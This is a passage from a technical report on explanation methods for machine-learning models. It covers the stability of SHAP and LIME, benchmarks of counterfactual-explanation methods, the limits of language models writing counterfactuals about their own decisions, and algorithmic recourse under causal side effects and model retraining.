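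The researchers trained 85 models each on datasets of Californian house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, all built from decision trees. The researchers explained 50 test cases with SHAP and LIME, shifted single features by a fixed amount, and recorded how often each expected relation failed.

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
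|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a feature with a score near zero has little effect on the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
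| The scores of the top two features are in proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row is the most relevant to instability. When two models had different top features, their behaviour usually did not differ in the way the explanations suggested. The relation has two conditions, so if each held half the time by chance, the relation would fail about 75% of the time, which is close to the observed rates. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explanation method.

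The evidence for this is limited. The top features differed in only 10% to 12% of the comparisons for SHAP and at most 3% for LIME. The tests also assume that a score should predict the effect of a small shift. SHAP does not compute that effect, so a failure in the third or fifth row need not mean the SHAP values are wrong.

LIME's greater consistency is also ambiguous. For wine, it gave all 27 models the same top feature in nearly every case. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME's simple linear fits hide real differences between the models.

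### When instability is a fault

The clearest fault is when the same method, run twice on the same model and input, gives different explanations. The decision is the same, so any difference is estimation error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that, with random sampling, the top feature differed between runs in 42.9% of comparisons for a neural network trained on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit. On two other datasets, the usual top feature stayed first about 96% of the time. The distance between the lists of scores barely reflected the instability, because a small change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order.

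More computation reduces this error, but it does not remove differences between models. Caraker and colleagues ran a control experiment with 435 pairs of features. When they repeated KernelSHAP on one model, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and a larger sample of background cases cut this to 4%. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

When the explanation changes after retraining, the tester can check whether the model's behaviour has changed too. For example, the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ agree on every real case, but setting $x_1$ to 0 and leaving $x_2$ alone changes only the output of $f$, so different explanations are correct. If two models respond to every relevant change in the same way and still get different explanations from the same method, the method is at fault. A stability test without this check would penalise a faithful method and reward an edge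 detector, whose output never depends on the model.

Whether a correct but unstable explanation is useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between two goals. An explanation that traces one model's output back to its inputs should include even erratic influences, while an explanation used to learn about the phenomenon the model predicts should include only stable ones. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurement matters for cancer should not draw conclusions from a ranking that changes with the random seed. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, but stability matters to them too, because advice based on that model may fail after retraining.

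All these checks assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be accurate, but explanations can be made misleading on purpose. This is one reason why Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider them unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused.

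## Benchmarks of counterfactual explanations

Many different changes can reverse the same decision, so every provider of counterfactual explanations has to choose among them. A bank that wants to reveal little can choose a counterfactual that suits it and still tell the truth. Benchmarks compare methods on properties that give reasons for preferring one counterfactual to another, such as proximity, sparsity and plausibility. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure these properties.

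### The formulas

Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ a counterfactual, $Y'$ the set of outputs that count as the desired decision, and $s_j$ a scale for feature $j$.

| Property | Common measure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if $f(x')\in Y'$, otherwise 0 | High |
| Proximity | $d(x,x')=\sum_j \lvert x_j-x'_j\rvert/s_j$ | Low |
| Sparsity | The number of features with $x_j\neq x'_j$ | Low |
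| Plausibility | $\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x',r_i)$, where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the nearest real cases | Low |
| Diversity | $\det K$, where $K_{ij}=1/\bigl(1+d(x'_i,x'_j)\bigr)$ | High |

A benchmark usually reports validity as the share of cases where the method succeeds. When the model predicts a number, such as a house price, Dandl and colleagues instead measure how far the new output is from the nearest acceptable value.

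Plausibility has no agreed measure. Some researchers estimate the probability of $x'$ under a statistical model of the data. Others train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds real cases, and measure how badly it rebuilds $x'$.

The diversity formula comes from DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020. The determinant is 0 if two of the counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as the distance between every pair grows.

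### How the distance decides the answer

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 or a debt of at most £10,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £15,000 can gain approval by changing either figure. The typical spread between customers is £20,000 for income and £4,000 for debt.

| Change | Distance in raw units | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
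| Income from 30 to 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Debt from 15 to 10 | 5 | 1.25 |

In raw units the debt change is nearer, so the applicant would be told that a smaller debt would have been enough. After scaling, the income change is nearer. Both counterfactuals are valid and each changes one feature, so validity and sparsity do not distinguish them.

Measuring distance in raw units is hard to defend, because the result would change if the lender recorded debt in pounds and income in thousands. The features can be scaled in several ways. Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation. Gower's distance, a common choice in benchmarks, divides each difference by the feature's full range and averages over the features. The What-If Tool, which finds the nearest real case with a different decision, divides by the standard deviation.

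A single customer can change which counterfactual is nearer under Gower's distance, which divides each change by the feature's range. If incomes run from 10 to 110 and debts from 0 to 20, an income change of 10 is 10% of the range and a debt change of 5 is 25%, so the counterfactual that changes income is nearer. If one new customer has a debt of 80, the same debt change is only about 6% of the range, and the counterfactual that changes debt becomes the nearer one. The median absolute deviation would hardly change, but if more than half of the customers have no debt, it is zero for debt and a distance that divides by it is undefined.

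None of these scales measures effort. Incomes may vary widely between people, but few people can raise their own by 10,000 pounds. This applicant might find it easier to pay off 5,000 pounds of debt.

### How the search methods trade off the properties

The objective in Wachter and colleagues' search has no term for plausibility, so the search tends to stop near the decision boundary, whether or not real cases lie there. The search also needs a useful gradient, and the lender's rule has none at (30, 15). Models built from many decision trees also lack useful gradients, and Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE* that such models are often among the best for tabular data.

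DiCE searches for $k$ counterfactuals together, by minimising

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(x'_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,x'_i)-\lambda_2\det K.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control the trade-off between proximity and diversity. With the scaled distance, the pair (40, 15) and (41, 15) has an average distance of 0.525 from the applicant and a diversity of 0.09. The pair (40, 15) and (30, 10) has an average distance of 0.875 and a diversity of 0.87. The second pair, which gives the applicant two meaningfully different options, scores better on the objective only if $\lambda_2$ is more than about 0.45 times $\lambda_1$.

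NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) starts by finding the nearest real case that has a different decision and is correctly classified by the model. It then copies that case's values into the original input one feature at a time until the decision changes. At each step, it chooses the feature whose copied value gives the highest reward. The reward for sparsity is how far the model's score moves towards the other decision. The reward for proximity divides that movement by the added distance, and the reward for plausibility multiplies it by the reduction in an autoencoder's error.

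Suppose the nearest approved customer has an income of 45 and a debt of 8, and copying either figure alone is enough for approval. Measured in the same typical spreads, copying the income adds a distance of 0.75 and copying the debt adds 1.75, so the proximity reward selects (45, 15). This income is 5,000 pounds more than the lender requires, because NICE copies values from real customers instead of searching for the decision boundary. But it always finds an answer if the data contain one suitable case, since copying every value reproduces that case. On 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that greater plausibility meant less proximity or sparsity.

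MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals) lets a user choose a trade-off between the measures after the search. It evolves a population of candidates and returns every one that no other candidate beats on all the measures together. Dandl and colleagues compared it with extended versions of NICE and the What-If Tool's method. MOC's counterfactuals on average changed fewer features and were nearer the original, while NICE's were closer to the training data. The What-If method was the fastest but changed the most features.

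Density-based methods account for plausibility during the search. FACE links real cases that lie close together, ignores those in sparse regions, and selects a counterfactual that the applicant could reach through the links. C-CHVAE searches the compressed space of an autoencoder. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) present LiCE in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*. LiCE estimates the probability of each candidate with a sum-product network and can find the nearest counterfactual that is at least as probable as the median training case.

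On the dataset Give Me Some Credit, that requirement raised the average distance from 5.9 to 11.0 and the average number of changed features from 2.1 to 4.4. With the requirement, LiCE also failed to find a counterfactual within its time limit for 40% of the cases, whereas without it LiCE found one for every case.

### What the benchmarks found

Early studies used different data, models and measures, so their results were hard to compare. CARLA, a software library that Pawelczyk and colleagues released in 2021, made 11 methods and a common set of measures available through one interface. Riccardo Guidotti's survey and benchmark, first published in 2022, compared methods on properties including minimal change, actionability, diversity and running time, and no method guaranteed all of them.

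Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) argue in *CEL* that CARLA did not fix enough of the experimental set-up. Their library fixes the data splits, preprocessing, models and measures for 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for regression. They train two models for each dataset and repeat the test on five splits of the data. They score plausibility by the log-probability of the counterfactual under a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability distribution. The table gives their main results on the classification datasets for methods that explain one case at a time.

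| Property | Strongest results | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | C-CHVAE and PPCEF, near-perfect | CADEX, moderate on mixed data; Artelt, highly variable |
| Proximity | CADEX, then PPCEF and C-CHVAE | SACE |
| Sparsity | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | None singled out |
| Log-probability | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | DiCE and CADEX below the leaders |
| Average time | C-CHVAE, 11.7 seconds | CEGP, 474.4 seconds |

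PPCEF uses a normalizing flow in its search, CADEX makes constrained changes along the model's gradient, CEGP moves towards typical cases of the desired class, and SACE adapts past cases. Artelt is a density-based method named after its first author.

Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything. For models that predict numbers, however, Wachter and colleagues' 2017 search did better than CEARM, the only other method tested. Both missed the target by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 2017 search took 7.4 seconds rather than 69.5 and produced more plausible inputs. The library also includes methods that look for one rule for everybody. One of these, AReS, reversed only 17% of the decisions on the Adult census data.

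PPCEF's plausibility result should be read with some caution. PPCEF searches for inputs that are probable under a normalizing flow, and the benchmark also uses a normalizing flow to score plausibility. Furman and Zięba, who co-wrote the benchmark, also helped develop PPCEF. A different measure of plausibility would be a stronger test.

Two of the results also look very different in Němeček and colleagues' experiments. They explained 500 cases from each of three datasets and scored plausibility by the negative log-probability, so lower is better. These are the scores for German Credit:

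| Method | Valid | Distance | Features changed | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.2% | 27.7 | 8.7 | 51.0 |
| C-CHVAE | 11.6% | 12.9 | 6.6 | 32.3 |
| FACE, nearest-neighbour version | 28.2% | 18.6 | 7.1 | 44.2 |
| Nearest valid input, no density term in the search | 99.4% | 4.4 | 2.3 | 43.6 |
| LiCE, at least median probability | 99.4% | 4.4 | 2.1 | 29.9 |

DiCE made the fewest changes in CEL but changed nearly nine features in the study by Němeček and colleagues. A likely reason is that they asked DiCE for up to ten diverse counterfactuals and kept the most probable one, not the sparsest. C-CHVAE had near-perfect validity in CEL but only 11.6% in their study, and 13.4% on the Adult data that both studies used. Part of the gap may arise because Němeček and colleagues count a case as a failure when the method returns no counterfactual, while CEL reports coverage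 separately.

The set-up may also have put some of the methods compared with LiCE at a disadvantage. FACE and two other methods had identical validity on each dataset (79.8% on Adult and 28.2% on German Credit), which suggests that, as configured, they explained only one of the two possible decisions.

Averages over successful cases can hide such failures. On Give Me Some Credit, one autoencoder method had the best average probability, but it produced valid counterfactuals for only 1.2% of the cases. LiCE, like PPCEF, did well on a measure that it optimises, but when Němeček and colleagues used artificial data with known probabilities, LiCE's counterfactuals were about as probable as those of other good methods.

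### Valid counterfactuals in stray regions

Even a counterfactual with good scores can depend on an accident of training. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a learned model that happens to approve a small pocket of applicants with incomes between 31 and 32 and debts around 15. The nearest counterfactual is then (31, 15). It is valid, sparse and very close to the applicant, but no approved customer in the training data has such figures.

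In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same decision, and the decision does not change along the path. They call other counterfactuals "unjustified". In practice, they approximate the path with a chain of closely spaced sample points.

To measure the risk for one input, they sample points around it, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with a different decision. They group the points that receive that other decision into connected clusters. They then widen the search to check whether each cluster connects to a training case, and treat any cluster that never does as unjustified.

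Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the data and model. The highest figure was for criminal-recidivism data, where on average 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On Boston housing data, 63% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, compared with 29% with a support vector machine, which draws a smoother boundary.

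Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On a small dataset of iris flowers, only 63% to 70% of the results were justified. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% were justified, so the methods returned unjustified counterfactuals much less often than the share of them nearby would suggest. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that some methods move farther from the original input and so are more likely to leave an unjustified region.

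Whether an unjustified counterfactual is a bad explanation depends on its use. It accurately describes the model, and an engineer would want to know about the isolated pocket it reveals, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants a reason grounded in earlier patients. Justified counterfactuals can still be implausible. An income of 40 million pounds counts as justified because an unbroken path connects it to ordinary approved incomes, even though there may be no applicant with that income.

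### Realistic counterfactuals that misdescribe the model

One response to stray regions is to require realistic counterfactuals. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that this requirement can hide what the model has learned. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a picture of a 9 into a 7.

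Three methods altered an image of a 9 so that a neural network would classify it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method that seeks confident predictions produced what looked like an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a network. REVISE, which searches the compressed space of an autoencoder, produced a much more realistic 7. All three results are valid counterfactuals because the network gave each a high probability of being a 7. A person who saw only the realistic 7 would not learn that the network also classifies a barely altered 9 as a 7.

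Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate fit with the data from fit with what the model has learned about the data. They call the latter "faithfulness", a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this report. To measure it, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the model's score for the desired class. This gives a sample $\hat X$ of inputs that the model associates with the class. The two measures are average distances to that sample and to a sample $X$ of real cases from the class:

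$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{1}{|\hat X|}\sum_{z\in\hat X}\mathrm{dist}(x',z),\qquad \text{implausibility}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{z\in X}\mathrm{dist}(x',z).$$

Their own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to Wachter and colleagues' search: one for inputs that the model associates only weakly with the class, and one for uncertain predictions. The table gives results for Californian housing data; lower scores are better.

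| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

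For ordinary networks, REVISE produced the most realistic counterfactuals and ECCCo the most faithful ones. For networks that had also learned to generate data, the two methods scored almost the same. This supports the claim that the conflict between realism and faithfulness comes largely from the model and shrinks when the model has learned what real cases look like.

The evidence for ECCCo is weaker. Its search lowers the same quantity that guides the sampling, which partly explains its lead on unfaithfulness. The lead is also small. On the digits, with an ordinary network, all the methods scored between 0.243 and 0.248. An ordinary classifier never learns to generate inputs, so the sample may contain strange inputs that happen to raise its score but are poor evidence of how it treats real ones. The example of the 9 and the 7 is more persuasive than the scores because it doesn't need such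 a sample.

If implausible counterfactuals reveal a flaw in the model, one can try to repair it. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, 2026) does this by generating counterfactuals during training and adjusting the model until they become plausible and actionable. The resulting models were also harder to fool with adversarial examples.

### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

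A large language model can classify a loan application or a patient's record and then write its own counterfactual when asked. No search is run outside the model, so the counterfactual is not guaranteed to be valid. A tester can check it by submitting the changed input in a new conversation.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tests whether seven open models can write valid counterfactuals for their own answers on six datasets. For movie reviews, six of the seven models wrote counterfactuals that were valid at least 84% of the time. For school mathematics, where the model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer became a given number, validity was between 0% and 13%. In one case, the target was 25, but the model wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22, and it answered 26 when it was given that problem in a new conversation.

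Testing the changed input in a new conversation can greatly affect the validity score. On the mathematics problems, the model Mistral Small had a validity of 0% in a new conversation but 86% when the earlier exchange was still in its context. That exchange contained the target number, so the model could repeat it without solving the problem. A validity score from the same conversation is therefore poor evidence of how the model would respond to the changed input alone.

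Validity is also easy to achieve with a large enough change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They built three small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features and every combination of their values, up to 1,936 inputs. By asking a model for its decision on every input, they could find the true nearest counterfactual. They then measured how much farther the model's own counterfactual went:

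$$\text{excess distance}=d(x,x')-\min_{z:\,f(z)=y'}d(x,z).$$

The excess is measured in Gower distance, so a value of 1 would span the whole dataset. The seven models usually produced valid but far from minimal counterfactuals when they were free to make any change. When told to make the smallest possible change, they usually made edits too small to reverse the decision, and average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Validity for OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% on all three datasets to about 40%.

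| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any change allowed | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance of valid answers, smallest change requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the nearest, any change allowed | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the nearest, smallest change requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

The large changes were often trivial. To turn a cheap house into one worth over 1.5 million dollars, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such an answer is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about the model's decision boundary. The edits that were too small are worse, because they would not change the prediction. A patient might be wrongly told, for example, that slightly lower blood pressure would change theirs.

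Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the failures. The choice of distance measure did not explain them, since the pattern appeared with all four measures they tried on one model. Unstable decisions did not explain them either, because 91.4% of that model's invalid counterfactuals on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also found that o3 could compare distances, since it identified the nearest of four candidates every time when given the formula.

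The models seemed instead to be poor at predicting their own decisions. In 30 of its reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict them, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling it to predict its own response at each step raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have overtaken, so the exact rates may no longer hold, but Mayne and colleagues found that generally stronger models were not clearly better at this task. Instead of relying on the model's self-knowledge, a user can have a program submit candidate changes in separate conversations and keep the smallest one that changes the model's decision, as the researchers did when they mapped each model's decisions.

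## Whether acting on a counterfactual changes the decision

A person can follow a counterfactual that scores well on every benchmark and still not get a different decision. A loan applicant, for example, often needs months to reach the figures it specifies, and the lender may be using a different model by the time they reapply.

### The assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that people easily overlook when they treat these explanations as advice.

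- *A change in a feature corresponds to an action.* Nobody can simply "increase income". People ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs, and these actions have other effects. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income (in thousands of pounds) plus twice their years in the current job is at least 50. Someone with an income of 40 and four years in the job scores 48, so an income of 42 would be enough. If they take a new job that pays 46, their years fall to zero and they score only 46. If they wait six months and get a raise of 1, they score 50 and qualify.
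- *The training data put features on a common scale.* One lender's data may equate a year in a job with 5,000 pounds of income, and another's with 10,000, so the two lenders may give the same applicant different advice.
- *The features matter only to this decision.* Staying in a job may help with a loan, but it is bad advice for someone who needs a new job for its health insurance.
- *The model stays fixed and behaves simply.* Lenders retrain their models regularly. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target loses the benefit. And loans differ in their interest rates, so the advice may lead to an expensive loan when the applicant wanted a cheap one.

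A lender could tailor its advice by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans, but that would invade their privacy. It could offer many alternatives and let applicants choose, but enough alternatives would reveal the model. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender free to choose the counterfactual could pick the one that leads to the most profitable interest rate.

### When one change causes another

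Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, base a formal criticism of counterfactual advice on the problem of side effects. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 scores 80. If their savings stay fixed, they must earn 20 more to be approved.

But suppose the applicant's savings rise by half of any increase in income. A raise of $t$ then adds $t$ to the score directly and another $2\times t/2=t$ through savings. The applicant needs 20 more points, so $2t=20$ and a raise of 10 is enough, bringing income to 50 and savings to 25. Following the original advice would mean a raise of 20, twice what is needed, and would bring income to 60, savings to 30 and the score to 120.

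A search for the nearest approved input would miss this option. The point (50, 25) differs from the original in both features, and it is farther away than (40, 30), where only savings change. The distance includes the extra 5 in savings, although the applicant gets it without any separate effort. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action $A$ instead of the nearest input:

$$\arg\min_A\ \mathrm{cost}(A)\quad\text{such that the model approves } x_A,$$

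where $x_A$ is the applicant's situation after the action and all its effects. To compute $x_A$, they first find the part of each feature that its causes do not explain. They hold that part fixed, change the feature the applicant acts on, and recalculate everything that depends on it. Here savings equal half of income plus a personal amount, which is $20-20=0$ for this applicant, so an income of 50 gives savings of 25.

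Changing just the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features do not affect any others. Side effects on other features can also work against the desired outcome. For example, a farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield also lowers its temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve.

For 50 people whom a model rated as bad credit risks, acting directly on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest actions found by a causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The counterfactual for one 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These comparisons assume the estimated causal model is correct, and under that model the easiest action cannot take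 more effort than any other. They therefore indicate how much effort causal knowledge could save, but they do not test whether the advice would work.

### What the causal method has to know

The calculation requires knowing which features affect which others and the equations for those effects. It also requires knowing that no unmeasured factor influences several features at once. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, no amount of data can in general guarantee that an action will work, unless the features it changes affect no others.

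Suppose half of all people have high savings, whatever their income. Income might have no effect on anyone's savings, or a higher income might turn every low saver into a high saver and every high saver into a low one. Even a randomised experiment would give the same results in both cases, but a low saver who got a raise would remain a low saver in the first case and become a high saver in the second.

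The same study offers two ways to manage with less knowledge. One averages over many possible equations and requires the expected approval score to clear the threshold by a safety margin:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_A)]\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f(x_A)]}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the advice safer but usually requires larger changes from the applicant. The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who match the applicant in every feature that the action does not affect. Both methods still need a correct diagram of which features affect which.

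The researchers tested the methods on simulated loan applications, for which they knew the true equations. Costs are percentages of the features' ranges.

| Causal knowledge used | Linear classifier: valid (cost) | Neural network: valid (cost) | Random forest: valid (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| One set of linear equations fitted to data | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
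| Average over many possible equations | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

With the linear classifier, advice based on a single estimate failed four times out of five. Averaging over estimates fixed this but required applicants to make modestly larger changes. In the simulation, however, every method used the correct causal diagram. A real lender would have to draw one from expert knowledge and could not fully check it against data.

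### When the model changes

Even a perfect account of causes may not help if the lender changes the model. In the example above, the applicant who reaches (50, 25) scores exactly 100. If the lender has increased the threshold to 105 by then, it will refuse the applicant again. A raise of 12.5 instead of 10 would have been enough under both thresholds.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested whether counterfactuals for one credit model also worked for others that predicted about equally well. They compared two methods that look for small changes with their own earlier method, which uses an autoencoder to stay close to real cases. The autoencoder's counterfactuals transferred better in almost every test but required larger changes. One example suggests why. For an applicant with a history of late payments, a small-change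 method recommended one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late but two more payments 60 to 89 days late, a combination that reflected a quirk of one model. The autoencoder's counterfactual had no late payments at all, which most models would rate favourably.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained the same type of model on a later or different dataset and counted how many of the counterfactuals the new model rejected. The table gives these failure rates for counterfactuals generated with the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

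| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | School results, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, after data corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

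These rates vary too much to suggest a typical figure. The school datasets had only 129 and 122 pupils, and a move between countries is a much bigger change than a routine update. But the bail and credit results still show that a lender cannot assume its advice will work after retraining. Recommendations from causal methods also failed. On the credit data, 96.1% of the causal recommendations for a random forest failed after the corrections, compared with none for logistic regression.

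Rawal and colleagues also argue that advice requiring less effort is more likely to fail, because a small change usually leaves the applicant just past the decision boundary. Suppose a linear model's boundary moves against applicants by $\delta$, and the distances by which counterfactuals clear the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with average $m$. The share that fails is then $1-e^{-\delta/m}$, or 63% when $\delta = m$. The general argument assumes that a change requiring more effort takes the applicant deeper into the approved region. This need not hold if the change requires more effort only because of its direction.

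Wachter and colleagues proposed a legal solution in which the lender treats a counterfactual as a promise and approves anyone who meets its conditions, even if the model has changed. This would protect the applicant from model changes, but the lender would sometimes have to make loans that its newer and perhaps better model rejects.

### Advice that survives another model

The technical solution to model changes is to build a margin into the counterfactual. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for a counterfactual that remains valid under the worst model within a set range of the current one. As Mishra and colleagues explain, each step of the search finds the most damaging change to the model's parameters, then improves the counterfactual against that altered model. ROAR's counterfactuals survive model changes well but lie somewhat farther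 from the original input.

A model that predicts equally well may have very different parameters, so later methods aim at the Rashomon set. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates that set by an ellipsoid around the current model's parameters and guarantees validity throughout the ellipsoid. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, instead works with a finite list of models, which can be of different types. The method, ORPM, looks for the change within a budget that does best with the least favourable model:

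$$\min_{x'}\max_{h\in H}\ \mathrm{loss}\bigl(h(x'),1\bigr)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{cost}(x,x')\le\delta,$$

where $H$ is the list and $\delta$ the budget. It alternates between finding a good change for a weighted mix of the models and giving more weight to the models that the change satisfies least.

Jabbari also measured how much this protection reduces the share of applicants who can succeed. The test used 24 linear models of German credit risk and limited each change to a distance of 2, after scaling each feature by its standard deviation. On average, 92.5% of applicants could satisfy any one model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model with a different change for each, and only 57.2% could do so with a single change. ORPM found such a change for 57.1%, so almost all of the loss came from requiring one change to satisfy every model, not from a weak search. With a limit of 5,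 ORPM succeeded for 99.7%.

Changes that succeeded on the listed models did not always succeed on new ones. The table shows how often all 24 listed models accepted a change and how often all 50 new linear models did.

| Data and budget | ORPM, listed models | ORPM, new models | ElliCE, listed models | ElliCE, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 2 | 59.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
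| German credit, 2 | 57.0% | 35.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| German credit, 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.0% |

The new models came from the same kind of ellipsoid that ElliCE assumes, which favours ElliCE. The budget of 50 in the last row is also far beyond what a real applicant could do. Requiring approval by all 50 models is a harsh test, since an applicant faces only one model at a time.

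A separate test with neural networks supports the argument that advice to make only small changes is fragile. A method that found the smallest change that worked on 12 listed networks often matched ORPM on those networks, but its changes worked on all 50 new networks in at most 2% of cases. A larger budget does not always help. Even with a budget of 10, ORPM satisfied all five decision trees trained on data about criminal defendants in only 78.5% of cases.

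### Being accepted and really improving

So far, success has meant approval, but a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and an applicant can sometimes gain approval without becoming any more likely to do so. In the earlier example, borrowing 10 from a relative would raise the applicant's savings to 30 and the score to 100, but it would also add a debt.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call approval "acceptance" and a real change in the predicted outcome "improvement". Their example is a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A counterfactual might recommend cough drops, which would get the visitor in without making them any less infectious. Knowing how the features affect each other does not prevent this, because the causal model also has to include infection itself. Their method therefore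 looks for the cheapest action that makes improvement likely enough:

$$\arg\min_A\ \mathrm{cost}(A)\quad\text{such that}\quad P(Y=1\mid \mathrm{do}(A),x)\ \ge\ \gamma,$$

where $Y=1$ means that the good outcome really occurs, $\mathrm{do}(A)$ means that the person takes the action, and $\gamma$ is the required confidence.

König and colleagues argue that this method benefits both lenders and applicants. If a lender guarantees approval for changes that do not improve anything, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may put effort into changes that no longer count once the model is retrained. A real improvement should count under any accurate model. In their experiments on simulated and partly simulated data, the method led to both improvement and acceptance when the causal knowledge was correct. It requires more causal knowledge than the earlier causal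 method, because the lender also has to know what makes people repay.

They would keep counterfactuals for people who want to contest a decision. Someone challenging the Covid model should learn that it relies on coughing, even though taking cough drops would be bad advice. They also accept that gaming a model may be justified if its purpose is morally questionable.

### Whether recourse makes decisions less accurate

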